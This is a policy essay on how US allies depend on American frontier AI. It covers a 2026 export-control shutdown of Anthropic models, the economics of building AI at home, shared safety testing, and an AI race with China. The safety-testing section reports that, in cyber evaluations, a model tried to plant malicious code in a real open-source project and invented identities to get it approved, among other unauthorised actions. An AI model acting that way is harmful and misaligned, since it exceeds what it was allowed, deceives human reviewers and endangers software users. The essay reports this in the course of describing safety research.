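A more abrupt episode followed in June 2026, just after Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". He calls this the first use of export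 controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The order treated British and Chinese engineers the same. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable was due back worldwide the next day.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Allied users could still use older American models, so they lost only the newest capabilities, and only for 19 days.

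How access was restored may matter more to allies than the shutdown did, because foreign partners lost their priority for the most powerful tools. Anthropic's partner programme for cyber defence had recently grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, while partners abroad waited. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that its successor, Mythos 5.1, was open only to selected American organisations in September.

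OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. It limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch about two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration has since finished a framework for reviewing new models but hasn't published it. One unknown is whether companies may share models with foreign governments at all, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

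Withdrawing access also hurts the United States. *The Trump administration’s ban on Anthropic’s AI models is a licensing regime*, from the newsletter Eye on AI, describes panic in Europe over dependence on American AI and delight among Chinese developers of open models, which users can download and keep. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals, which would be backfilling with the roles reversed. The threat of losing customers gives Washington a reason to restore access quickly, as it did for Fable.

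Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest a tiered system that Washington would negotiate with allies rather than impose on them. Allies would at least know the terms in advance, but an agreement on AI could still fail in a crisis, as a third of military alliances have when invoked.

### Buying American or building at home

How much a country should pay to protect itself against a cut-off depends on the loss it expects. Suppose a unit of AI services costs 1 from an American supplier and 1.5 from a national data centre. For each unit it had to do without for a year, an army would lose 10 and an ordinary office would lose 2. If a 19-day shutdown, about 5% of a year, happened every year, the expected annual loss per unit would be 0.52 for the army and 0.10 for the office.

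Building at home costs an extra 0.5, which is barely worthwhile for the army and a waste of money for the office. If such a shutdown happened only every other year, even the army should buy American.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also concludes, though without calculations, that middle powers need some capacity of their own but shouldn't try to be self-sufficient. However, a national data centre gives less protection than it seems to. Its chips still come from foreign suppliers, and an American company may own the building. If Washington cut off access to American models, the centre would need another model to run, which might have to be Chinese.

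An ally can also reduce the risk of being cut off by making its partner depend on it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists as options specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the two AI superpowers. These work well together, because Washington would be more reluctant to cut off the Netherlands, which supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines, than a country that only buys. Hosting data centres helps for the same reason. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to members of OPEC, the oil producers' group, and think even a single-digit percentage of world compute would give a bloc leverage if it could credibly take that share offline.

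Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think that middle powers can compete best in adopting frontier AI. A country that adopts it faster gets richer but loses more if access stops, so following this advice gives it more reason to keep spare capacity.

Allies could instead build a model together. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* reports Leicht's estimate that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what America's largest technology companies are spending in 2026, and the G7 members other than America could afford it. But Reed, who interviewed Leicht, says he thinks it probably won't happen.

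In the earlier club example, ten allies would each pay 10 for a joint model worth 15 to each, a gain of 5. If an American company with customers worldwide charges each ally only 2 for an equally good model, each gains 13 by buying it. The joint model is then better only if the chance of losing American access is above 62%. If losing access would also do 30 worth of damage to each ally, the threshold drops to 19%. A government's interest in a joint model therefore depends mostly on how much damage it thinks losing access would do.

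A joint model would also bring back free riding, because a second supplier would limit how much pressure Washington could put on any country, including countries that hadn't helped pay for the model.

### Sharing safety tests

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. During cyber tests in 2026, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, Ticong reports. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one case, a model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to get it approved, but a human reviewer rejected the code. The institute had switched off the developer's cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, so ordinary users wouldn't face quite the same behaviour.

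British taxpayers paid for these tests, but people everywhere can benefit from them. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring after the episode, and earlier British findings had led it to change its safeguards. Governments will probably pay for too few tests like these, as with other public goods.

Testing also has private benefits. A government learns what a model could do to its own networks and trains experts who can advise it in a crisis. According to LawAI, Germany is setting up its own institute, whose first task seems to be assessing what advanced models mean for German cybersecurity. The joint-products model therefore better explains why governments test at all, although the published results are a pure public good.

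Several institutes may also find more flaws than one would. If two independent teams each had a 70% chance of finding a flaw, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of them found it. The gain would be smaller if the teams used the same methods. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that allies recognise each other's safety tests, which would save developers time but also make it easier for a government to leave the testing to others.

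But the testers need access to the model before release, and the United States can withhold it. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 in advance (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Two weeks later, news came that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason: "Because they're American companies". The White House had reversed itself by 11 October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

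The British lost access for a time even though they were offering something useful in return at no charge, and an ally that only consumes AI has less to bargain with.

### Would pooling calm a race with China?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a coalition of democracies would make AI safer. They say a close race pressures each side to cut corners on safety, and a clear lead eases that pressure. They want the coalition to keep its lead by changing where the world builds data centres, without speeding up construction overall.

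The argument depends on how much China speeds up in response. If pooling adds three months to the coalition's lead and China wins back two, the coalition still has an extra month for testing. If China wins back four, the coalition is worse off than before, and both sides are moving faster.

China currently has limited means to respond. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Chinese government has put more than $150 billion into the AI supply chain since 2014, so the country's output seems to depend more on what its factories can make than on how alarmed the government is. Pooling would also increase the American side's compute by only a quarter, from 72% of the world total to 90%, even if every country outside China joined the United States.

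The arms-race models suggest a greater danger if the coalition is unreliable, because arms levels rise further when the enemy counts all the allies' arms but the allies discount one another's. If the June order leads allies to build spare data centres and their own AI models, China may see only a larger Western total. This inference comes from models of military races, and nobody has tested it on AI.

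A lead over China also wouldn't stop American companies from racing each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and each can lose them to the others in weeks. The coalition's lead would provide extra time for safety only if governments made the companies use it for that purpose.

AI models also differ from arms in how they can be copied. A developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Suppose this closes half the gap between a leader and a rival in a year. If the leader stays at 100 and the rival starts at 60, the rival reaches 80. If allies pool their efforts and lift the leader to 120, the rival reaches 90. The allies' 20 extra points widen the lead by only 10, from 20 to 30, because the rival gains the other 10 by copying.

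AI differs from tanks in that a rival can also free ride on a country's research, and may spend less on its own as a result. Since the leader also gets less for its money, spending could grow more slowly on both sides while their abilities stay close together.

Copying gives allies a weakest-link problem as well. A rival needs access through only one badly supervised customer, so every new member adds another place to guard. Hardware can leak in the same way. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of its compute. Tighter rules on access would reduce both kinds of leak but would make the models less dependable for allies. Even with a perfect copy of a model, a rival short of compute would still struggle to serve as many users or run as many instances at once.

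Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led jointly by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while preserving access to current, safe applications. Because the rival would face the same limits, an ally's restraint would not weaken its own side, provided everyone complied. The plan relies heavily on verification because the members wouldn't trust each other. A country that secretly trained a more powerful model could gain a lead over the others, so the agreement's strength would depend on its ability to detect such attempts.
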